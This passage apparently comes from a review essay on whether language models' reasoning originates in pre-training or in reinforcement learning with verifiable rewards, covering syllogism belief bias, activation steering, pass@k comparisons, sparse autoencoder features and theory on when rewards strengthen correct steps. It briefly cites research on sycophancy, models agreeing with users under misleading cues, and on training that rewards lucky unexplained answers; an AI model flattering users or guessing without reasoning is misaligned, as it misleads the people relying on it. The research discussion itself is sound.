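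*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which steers a model using the difference between its average activations on arguments it judged correctly and on those it judged incorrectly. They tested it on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's tables label the unsteered versions "Base Model", though these are also instruction-tuned. Steering raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74%, but two of the eight models did not improve when they answered without worked examples in the prompt.

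Steering in one direction mostly improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the other improved it on invalid ones. This suggests that steering changes how readily a model answers "valid" more than how well it tells valid arguments from invalid ones. Valentino and colleagues' content-effect score also mixes these up. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones of equal plausibility. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "valid" and a model that judges only by plausibility would both score 50.

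To get around this limit, they compared each argument's activations with those of labelled examples, used the nearest matches to guess whether the argument was valid, and steered the model towards that answer. Accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%. The activations evidently contained information about validity that the model's answers didn't fully reflect. However, the labelled examples appear to have used the same argument forms as the test, so the method may have matched arguments to particular forms already labelled as valid or invalid.

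Maraia and colleagues had similar success with six instruction-tuned models. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version, using statements such as "All A are B", and trained small networks to turn the activations for the ordinary version into activations like those for an abstract one. On English syllogisms, the average score (accuracy times one minus bias) rose from 58 to 97. Networks trained only on English also raised the average from 48 to 86 in six widely used languages, including Chinese, so the networks can't be relying only on English wording.

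Maraia and colleagues treat accuracy on abstract syllogisms as the upper limit for this method, but every steered model exceeded it in English, so the small networks must have done more than remove distracting content. Their training used the correct labels to push valid and invalid arguments apart. The networks themselves may therefore have learned to classify the arguments, which is easier because the dataset has only 24 logical forms. The same concern applies to a separate classifier in the paper that predicted validity from the activations with about 95% accuracy. Testing these methods on forms absent from training would show whether they detect validity in general.

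### What base models show

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) tested GPT-2 Medium, an old base model with 345 million parameters. Their results are more direct evidence of what pre-training produced than results from instruction-tuned models, which can't establish this. They gave the model unfinished syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave C a higher probability than B. The task suits a base model because it only requires continuing a text.

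They traced the answer through the model's *attention heads*, the parts that move information between tokens. Early heads raise B's probability because they repeat the first premise. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises, and a head in a higher layer uses their output to lower B's probability. Later heads then carry C to the end of the sentence. This *circuit*, a small set of parts that work together, gets the right answer by suppressing a repeated term rather than by applying a rule of logic.

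Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by disabling it and, separately, by disabling the other attention heads. The circuit was enough to restore the model's performance on arguments that used letters or real words in true premises, but not on arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." Changing the subject of an argument ("pilots" in this example) should not affect the choice between the other two terms. It had almost no effect with letters, but with real words it weakened the preference for the right answer on average. The effect varied a lot between individual arguments. Kim and colleagues infer that knowledge from pre-training interferes with the circuit.

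The pattern also appeared in other small models, which Kim and colleagues seem to have tested as base models. Llama-3.2-1B correctly completed 81% of arguments with true premises and 70% of those with false premises. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 96% and 90%, even though its SAL is about as low as Llama-3.1-8B's. A base model with a low SAL can therefore still follow a simple syllogism to a false conclusion.

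These results support part of the claim about pre-training. A version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on argumentative texts had almost the same activation patterns as the original, so the circuit probably came from pre-training. But every argument in the study was valid, so the results don't show whether the model would also complete invalid ones. GPT-2 Medium's ability was also narrow. It chose the right term in 67% of arguments of the form "All A are B, all B are C", but in only 4% of the form "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are C."

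Instruction tuning can change belief bias considerably. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared two models before and after tuning, scoring belief bias separately on valid and invalid arguments. Both scores rose in T5-11B, while in OLMo-7B one rose and the other fell. Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, differ on how much of it is present before tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found most of the relevant attention heads already at work in the base model, though the early ones had more than twice the effect after tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that four of five base models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues that swayed their tuned versions. The overlap that Bertolazzi and colleagues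 found may also exist in base models, but this needs to be measured.

### What this means for SAL

Familiarity could affect SAL through the rule labels. DeepSeek-R1 judged each rule from short descriptions of its features, so it could have relied on whether the descriptions concerned the same topic. The patterns in the strict example, the sign ≡ and an algebraic equation, are closely related, while those in the noise example are not. Related patterns also tend to appear in the same solutions, which raises a rule's estimated probability. A model that has only learned which topics go together could therefore rank strict rules above noise and get a high SAL.

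The syllogism experiments avoid this problem by including cases where logic and familiarity conflict, and SAL needs similar cases. For example, "triangle" is almost as closely related to a² + b² = c² as "right-angled triangle" is, but the equation holds only for right-angled triangles. Conversely, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, although the two descriptions don't sound related. Comparing strict and noise rules whose descriptions are equally related would be a simple check. If the difference in probability disappeared, SAL would be measuring relatedness.

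A defender of SAL could reply that reliable associations are much of what a mathematical reasoner needs. Someone solving a quadratic equation can recall the quadratic formula and use it without deriving it. Textbook problems rarely have premises as odd as dolphins living in the desert. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, which might explain why models confuse validity with plausibility. In ordinary mathematics, the same regularity would make this confusion fairly harmless, and SAL could predict benchmark results even if it measured only association.

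This is a good defence of SAL as a predictor, but it requires giving up the stronger claim that the model distinguishes sound knowledge from unsound. Mathematics also often requires reasoning validly from false premises. To prove that √2 is irrational, one assumes that it equals a fraction in lowest terms and derives the false conclusion that the numerator and denominator are both even. A model could reproduce this proof from memory, but in an unfamiliar proof by contradiction it would have to follow the logic to conclusions it has strong reason to disbelieve.

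## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

If reasoning potential comes from pre-training, RLVR should mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. Supporters of this "sharpening" view have tested it by sampling base models many times, changing the sampling method, and steering the models' activations. Other researchers have tracked what changes inside models during RLVR.

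### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with trained versions released by Zeng and colleagues. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

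To see how the curves can cross, suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 100% on one and lowers it to 0% on the other, pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%. But the base model has the higher pass@k from seven attempts onwards, and with 64 attempts it almost certainly solves both problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain in this way why base models overtake trained ones as the number of attempts grows. The results of Yue and colleagues fit this explanation, because the number of Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly every time rose after RLVR, but so did the number it never solved.

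Yue and colleagues put the base models at a disadvantage by giving them no worked examples in the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such examples can substantially change a base model's score, and that base models often make formatting errors. Some of the trained models' lead at k = 1 may therefore come from making fewer formatting errors. The base models' lead at large k is more impressive given this disadvantage.

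Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained models' solutions were ones the base model might have written. They measured this with perplexity. If the base model gives the T tokens of a response the probabilities p₁ to p_T, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. But the test covered only two competition problems, with 16 responses from each model to each problem, and perplexity is an average over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would write once in a million attempts, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have typical perplexity even if the base model would almost never produce it. It would be better to check the least likely steps in each solution.

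The pass@k results are more convincing because the measure can evidently detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, stayed well above its base model however many attempts both had. In a separate set of RLVR runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR would change this.

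### Similar gains without training the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they drew answers from a base model and left its weights alone. They aimed to sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of every complete response y to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

If one response is three times as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 81 times as likely. There are too many possible responses to compute this distribution exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that repeatedly proposes changes to a sample and uses their probabilities to decide whether to keep them. They report that single answers produced this way were as accurate as those from a leading reinforcement learning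 method, and sometimes more accurate. Their sampling method needs no answer checker, but it uses more computation for each answer.

For this to work, the base model must often give correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones. This resembles the idea behind SAL, but concerns whole solutions rather than rules between features. It has the same weakness, since a solution can be probable merely because it resembles familiar text. The result is about single answers, so it doesn't show whether RLVR can also reach solutions to which the base model gives very low probability.

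Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether steering a base model could reproduce the effect of training. They trained a small SAE on sentences from a trained model's reasoning and used it to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they looked for a direction they could add to the base model's activations to make it produce such a step.

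The resulting hybrid runs both models on the same text. Where they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the trained model's activations determine which kind of step should come next, and the base model writes the token while the matching direction steers it. The share of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that this closes is the "gap recovered". On MATH500, the results included:

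| Trained model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Trained (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
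| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, and about 8% for the four trained purely by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for imitation, which matches their results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, a model that had both kinds of training. The two 32-billion-parameter models in the table are the best comparison, because they share a base model and finish with similar accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while imitation also teaches new steps.

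The control experiments show that the choice of direction matters. In the two models tested, replacing the directions with random ones of the same size made the hybrid less accurate than the base model. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

The hybrid still needs the trained model at every token, both to decide when to steer and to choose the direction. Knowing when to check a result may depend on noticing that something looks wrong, which could be a large part of what RLVR taught. Venhoff and colleagues also fitted the directions to make the base model predict the trained model's next tokens. Successful steering shows that the base model can respond to these directions when researchers add them, but the base model may seldom produce them unaided. For the two larger models, steering recovered only about half to 60%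 of the gap on the harder tests, so much of what those models gained remains unexplained.

### Error signals that stay the same during RLVR

The studies so far compare a model before and after training. Bangera and Gupta instead followed one model through 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600 of RLVR. The model was the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K.

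The model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that coverage shrank. But Bangera and Gupta measured pass@256 on only 128 problems, so the increase was from 121 solved problems to 124. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has only about a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a few such problems could produce a difference of three by chance. The result gives no sign that coverage shrank, but it can't show that the model learned to solve more problems.

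To look for internal changes, Bangera and Gupta took problems the model had solved correctly and introduced an error into an early step of each solution by adding 3 to a number, swapping an arithmetic operation or scaling a result. They then had the model write the rest of the solution, and trained probes to detect the error from the activations at a later number that depended on the faulty step.

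For the added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 checkpoints, a range about as wide as the uncertainty in a single measurement. The ranges for the other two errors were equally narrow. The probe did no better than guessing at the model's input, before any layer had processed the text, so it wasn't just detecting an unusual token.

As a control, Bangera and Gupta trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones using activations from correct solutions. Its AUROC was 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance (0.5) at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model gives its answer but did not change how it represents arithmetic errors.

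The control makes the flat result more informative because similar probes did find a change elsewhere, but they could still have missed a small improvement in error detection. There may also have been little left to improve. In a follow-up on five checkpoints, the AUROC averaged 0.983 at the sixth of the model's 16 layers, close to the maximum of 1. At the layer used in the main analysis, the follow-up AUROC was about 0.10 higher than the original, which Bangera and Gupta attribute to a larger sample of solutions. That difference is more than twice the range across all 13 checkpoints, so the level of the AUROC depends heavily on how they collected the data.

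One of the three errors, scaled results, may also show a trend. A straight line through the 13 checkpoints accounts for 34.5% of the variation in its AUROC. On a standard test that treats the checkpoints as independent, a trend this strong would appear by chance about 3.5% of the time. Bangera and Gupta describe the drift as indistinguishable from zero. With three errors tested, one such result isn't strong evidence against that description, and any change was small.

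The study shows a stable error signal during RLVR but not where it came from, because the comparison includes neither the base model nor the model just before RLVR. The signal could have developed in pre-training, in instruction tuning or in the first 200 steps of RLVR. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points, and a run that improved the model much more might also change its error signals.

### Features that appear during RLVR

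*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems for 58 steps and tracked the features of an SAE at every second step. They scored each feature by how much more strongly it fired on words associated with reasoning than on other words. Thirteen features scored near zero at first and clearly above zero by the end. The paper claims that these features represent reasoning behaviours the base model lacks and RLVR builds from scratch.

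It describes four of the thirteen. The first fires on the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a boxed result, which looks more like a habit of presentation than a new way of reasoning. The second fires on "we can write" before a new equation. The third fires at the start of structured steps such as "Identify the condition", and the fourth on words like "test" and "using".

The method can't establish that these features are new. The researchers trained the SAE on activations from the final checkpoint, so it was suited to finding features the trained model uses. They tracked those features from step 2 onward and never measured them in the base model. A feature for "we can write" will also seldom fire if a model rarely writes those words, so its score could rise because the model's style changed. One could test this by having the base model read the trained model's solutions. If the feature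 fires as strongly in the base model as in the trained model, the base model already had it and RLVR only made the phrase more common.

New features weren't associated with better results either. The researchers also trained separate copies of the model on easy, medium and hard problems, rating difficulty by how many of eight attempts the base model got right. Training on hard problems produced 35 features that didn't emerge with the other two sets, but average accuracy on five tests rose only from 30.9% to 31.9%. Training on medium problems produced 4 such features and raised accuracy to 38.1%. According to the paper, training on hard problems often strengthened superficial patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry, and weakened features linked to reasoning.

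The same study contains a clear case of RLVR reinforcing bad reasoning. The researchers trained the model on a single geometry problem that it sometimes answered correctly, with 40, without any working, and the checker rewarded those attempts. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. This supports the mechanism suggested for SAL, in which rewarding lucky successes strengthens whatever produced them. However, training on other hard problems had the opposite effect, and one of them raised MATH500 accuracy from 64.0% to 71.4%. The result seems to depend on which successful attempts the model produces.

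*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) studied tic-tac-toe, where a program can list every position and its best moves. The researchers trained three small instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning and examined their activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The trained models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time. Before training, they did so at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the required answer format.

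In the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main change was in how its activations grouped the positions. Nagar and Tan measured this with an *F-statistic*, which is larger when labelled groups are further apart relative to the variation within them. In a middle layer, it changed as follows:

| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
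| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which positions are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 |

The model came to group positions mostly by the stage of the game, which anyone can tell by counting the pieces. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a position, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when they drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. They conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models to make better use of information already in the prompt, without adding or removing information about the game.

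The behavioural results support the first part of this conclusion better than the F-statistics do. Nagar and Tan calculated the F-statistics from a two-dimensional map of the activations made with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances. Strategic information could therefore be present in the activations but barely affect the map. The F-statistic for strategic information also more than doubled, though it stayed low. The model must have used something beyond the stage of the game, because in positions with at least five legal moves it chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves.

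### Small gains that add up over many steps

Wang and colleagues offer a way for RLVR to produce new abilities by sharpening old ones. If a solution needs M steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p_j, its chance of getting the whole solution right is

$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{M}p_j$$

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a 10-step problem about 11% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 95% brings this to 60%. With 50 steps, the same improvement takes the model from about one success in 70,000 attempts to one in 13. Given 256 attempts at the problem (pass@256), the model would almost certainly fail before the improvement and almost certainly succeed after it. This would look like an entirely new ability, although the model could already do every step fairly well.

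Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented systems of algebra, chosen so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. In one of them, the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25 and wrap around after Z, and each position is added separately. Combining (A, C, Z) with (B, B, C) gives (B, D, B). The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations together.

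Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the problems in that 22.6% was about 60%. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

This is good evidence that practice on short problems can make longer ones solvable. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, because most of the models had already been instruction-tuned. Rewards on the single operations also started near zero, so some of the early improvement may have come from learning the notation or the expected answer format, rather than from getting better at a step the models could already do.

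Wang and colleagues count their results against the sharpening view, since RLVR made it possible to solve problems that had seemed out of reach. A supporter of sharpening could accept the results and reply that the base model could already do the individual steps. The two sides disagree partly about whether "ability" refers to individual steps or to whole problems. The second meaning matters more to someone who wants the problems solved, but the first may be enough for the claim that reasoning originates in pre-training, provided that the base model has all the necessary steps and can put them together.

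By the same arithmetic, the order of training problems could matter. In the 50-step example, a model with 80% accuracy per step would almost never succeed in the eight attempts that RLVR typically samples, so it would get no useful reward. If practice on shorter problems first raised its accuracy per step to 95%, it would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and RLVR could then train it on the long problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum of this general kind can take models beyond what their base models can do.

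The Llama and Gemma models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also got worse at some single operations they had done well before training, while Qwen had few such losses. RLVR maximises the average reward, so a model can improve overall while losing some of its earlier abilities. Such losses could help explain the narrower coverage that Yue and colleagues found.

### How much pass@k can settle

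Much of this evidence uses pass@k to judge what a base model can do, but lucky guesses make this difficult to judge. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues used up to roughly that many samples.

To check whether the models were guessing, they read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the base models' lead, though the AIME sample is very small.

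Correct programs are harder to guess because they have to pass a set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves in programming. But before RLVR, the models they compared there had gone through instruction tuning or learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Those results show that RLVR narrowed what the models could do, but not that their abilities came from pre-training.

The opposite problem is that a model can fail every attempt and still have some chance of success. If its true success rate is 2.3%, it will fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time. The problems that Wang and colleagues treat as initially unsolvable could therefore include some that the models would have solved once in 50 or 100 attempts. More attempts would detect lower success rates but could never establish a rate of zero, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.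 Even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, so if every possible output counts as an existing ability, no result could show that reinforcement learning had added a new one.

The number of attempts that RLVR samples sets a more useful limit. If training samples eight attempts at each problem, a solution that appears once in 20 attempts will soon earn a reward, but one that appears once in 70,000 will probably never earn any. Predicting what RLVR can do with a base model therefore requires knowing how often the model produces a solution, as well as whether it can.

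## What a base model needs before reinforcement learning can help

Even when RLVR samples a correct solution, the reward may not favour the right steps, because successful attempts can contain wrong steps and failed attempts can contain right ones. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri work out when RLVR strengthens a correct step and when it suppresses one. Other researchers have changed what a model learns before RLVR and measured how that affects the final result, which they couldn't do by comparing finished models.

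### When a reward strengthens a correct step

Barzilai and colleagues treat a solution as a fixed number of steps. At each step the model chooses one operation from a fixed list, and a checker looks only at the final output. The *task-advantage ratio* of an operation is the chance of a verified answer if the model chooses it at that step, divided by the chance if the model chooses something else:

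$$\rho=\frac{P(V=1\mid A)}{P(V=1\mid \text{not }A)}$$

V = 1 means that the checker accepts the answer, and A means that the model chose the operation.

Suppose a model begins a problem by writing the right equation in 500 of 1,000 attempts. It reaches a verified answer in 30% of the attempts with the equation and 10% of those without it, which gives 150 successes with the equation and 50 without. The equation appears in half of all attempts but in three quarters of the successful ones, so training on the successes makes it more common.

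Now suppose the model is bad at solving the equation after writing it. It reaches a verified answer in 5% of the attempts with the equation and in 10% of those without it, perhaps by guessing. The ratio is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Only 25 of the 75 successes contain the equation, so training makes the equation less common, even though writing it was the right step.

The theorem makes this exact for a simple form of RLVR that learns only from successful attempts. On average, one update changes the score that determines the operation's probability in proportion to

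$$P(A\mid V=1)\,\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

This product equals P(A | V = 1) − P(A), the operation's share of the successes minus its share of all attempts. In the two examples, that is 0.75 − 0.50 and 0.33 − 0.50. Only the last factor can be negative, so the ratio alone determines the direction of the change. The other factors affect its speed, so an operation that the model almost never uses will become more common slowly, even if its ratio is high.

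Barzilai and colleagues also prove that RLVR can reach any accuracy short of 100% if the correct operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step and every other operation's ratio stays below 1. Their upper bound on the training needed grows with the square of the solution's length. It also grows as α shrinks and as the base model becomes less likely to choose the right operation at its weakest step.

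The size of α depends partly on the problem. If each wrong step halves the chance of a verified answer, the right step has a ratio of 2, however long the solution is. The ratio can be much closer to 1 in *parity* problems. In one version, the model has to multiply certain entries in a list of 1s and −1s without being told which entries count. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so a nearly correct selection succeeds no more often than a bad one. If the list has 20 entries and the model selects at random, the right choice at each entry has a ratio only about two millionths above 1.

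### How a weak model can settle on the wrong procedure

Barzilai and colleagues use a tiny game to show that the base model matters too. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts two 1s after either prompt, but accepts two 2s only after a 1. A model that always writes 1s is therefore right every time, while one that always writes 2s is right half the time.

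Let p be the model's initial chance of writing 1 at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds only by writing another 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and a prompt of 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the correct first digit is

$$\rho=\frac{p}{(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts at p = 0.3 has a ratio of 0.86, so training lowers p. That lowers the ratio further, and the model ends up always writing 2, with an accuracy of 50%. A model that starts at p = 0.4 has a ratio of 1.33 and ends up always right.

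Before training, these two models have almost the same accuracy, 33.5% and 34%. So accuracy before RLVR doesn't always predict accuracy afterwards, and a measure like SAL, which looks at smaller parts of a solution, could in principle help. Accuracy also rises in both models, so an improving score doesn't show that a model is learning the right procedure.

The trap depends on conditions that real training may not meet. The model in the proof chooses by position and can't respond to the prompt. A model that could respond to it would learn to write 1s after a prompt of 2, since no other answer succeeds there. The trap also requires most of the rewarded attempts to come from the easier prompt. If training used equal numbers of successes from both prompts, at least half would consist of 1s, and p would rise from any starting point. Barzilai and colleagues say they resample each prompt until an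 attempt succeeds, which seems to produce this balance, but their theorem assumes that training draws from all successes together.

### A likely case in real models

Something similar seems to have happened when Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each question described a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with all the probabilities needed to answer it. There were three kinds of question:

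- *Association* questions asked for the probability of one variable after observing another.
- *Intervention* questions asked for it after someone had set another variable to a chosen value.
- *Counterfactual* questions asked how one variable would have turned out if another had been different, given something that was in fact observed.

Answering usually requires *marginalisation*, which means adding up probabilities over the possible values of the other variables. All three models tried this before RLVR, but the smallest rarely succeeded. After RLVR, it often gave a number without calculating. Lu and colleagues suggest that its high failure rate may explain this change. In the terms of the theorem, marginalisation probably had a ratio below 1 for this model, because calculating nearly always failed and guessing occasionally worked. Also, a fifth of the reward was for giving an answer in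 the right format, which the model could do just as easily when guessing.

The two larger models kept marginalising and increasingly summed out one or two variables at a time, which avoids very long formulas. They also made fewer mistakes in their derivations. On association and intervention questions, they did better after RLVR than after fine-tuning to answer directly. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse with RLVR on every kind of question.

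On counterfactual questions, RLVR did worse than this fine-tuning at every size. In the solutions that Lu and colleagues read, no model attempted the standard method before or after RLVR, and explaining the method in the prompt made little difference to accuracy. RLVR apparently had no successful uses of the method to reward.

These results fit the theorem, but they come from models of different sizes, which differ in much more than their ability to marginalise. All three had also gone through instruction tuning, so the failures don't show what pre-training contributed.

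### Why a high ratio is not the same as soundness

A step's task-advantage ratio, unlike its validity, depends on which model takes it. In the earlier example, the right equation had a ratio of 3 in a model that could solve it and 0.5 in a model that couldn't. A base model could separate sound rules from unsound ones perfectly and still have low ratios for sound steps if it makes mistakes carrying them out. An unsound shortcut that often reaches the right answer would have a ratio above 1, and RLVR would strengthen it. The theorem therefore supports the view that the base model matters, but not Wu and colleagues' claim that what matters is its ability to recognize soundness.

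The proof by Barzilai and colleagues can't settle the dispute about sharpening either, because it assumes that the model's skills are fixed and that RLVR changes only how often the model uses each one. They justify this assumption partly by citing the results of Yue and colleagues.

They leave open whether anyone can measure the ratio in a real language model. One way to measure it would be to stop a solution just before a step, insert either that step or an alternative, and sample a few hundred continuations of each. Doing this for some of the rules that DeepSeek-R1 labelled would show whether "strict" rules have higher ratios than noise. If they did, SAL would have the link to RLVR's mechanism that it currently lacks.

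### Changing what a model learns in pre-training

Outsiders don't know exactly what text Qwen or Llama models were trained on, so they can't tell which part of it made the difference. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another and turns it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Because the program generated the network, it can check each step, and a solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

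In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RLVR made the model more accurate on these problems on the first attempt, but didn't raise pass@128. On longer problems it did raise pass@128, by up to 42%, when the RLVR problems were just beyond the pre-training range, with 11 to 14 operations. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect. They conclude that RLVR sharpens what pre-training has covered well and extends the model's abilities at the edge of what it can do.

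Another experiment tested how much of a new setting a model has to see in pre-training before RLVR can transfer its skill there. The pre-training text contained problems of every length, from 2 to 20 operations, in one story setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. The researchers varied the number of these two-operation problems, then applied RLVR to both settings equally, at every length. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RLVR did not transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, the model generalised even to problems with 20 operations in the second setting.

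The minimum for these models therefore lies between 0.1% and 1%, which is 10 million to 100 million tokens if the shares refer to tokens. There is no reason to expect the same percentages in a model trained on ordinary text. The models may also fail partly because they have rarely seen the words of the second setting and so cannot write a solution in them, even if they can do the arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested *mid-training*, a stage between pre-training and RLVR that continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of text. They split a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RLVR, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat RLVR alone by 10.8%. Giving RLVR 80% of the budget worked best on these problems, while giving it 20% produced the best first-attempt accuracy on problems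 with 11 to 14 operations.

This result complicates the claim that reasoning potential comes from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mid-training stage may explain why Qwen models respond to RLVR so much better than Llama models. If so, the difference comes from reasoning text that developers deliberately selected late in training, and has less to do with how a model distinguishes textbooks from bad websites during general pre-training.

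### How rare the right examples can be

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of useful examples can be enough. They trained models from scratch to multiply a list of 1s and −1s. This is a version of parity in which every entry affects the answer, so it is very hard to solve in a single step but easy with a running product. A share p of the training examples showed the running product, and the rest gave only the answer.

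With 50 entries and p = 25%, the model's most likely output was no more accurate than a guess after millions of examples. RLVR then raised its accuracy to 100% almost at once. The model had already learned the long method during pre-training and used it correctly in about a quarter of its sampled answers, but guessed in the others. Its most likely output was still a short answer because, once the first digit fits the long method, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so stopping is more likely whenever p is below 1/3.

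The long method always gives the right answer and a guess does so half the time, so choosing the long method has a task-advantage ratio of 2. Each round of training on the successes therefore doubles the odds of choosing the long method, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3. If only 1% of the examples had shown the running product, the odds would start at 1:99, and the long method would still become more common than guessing after seven rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified model, provided the long examples are not exponentially rare.

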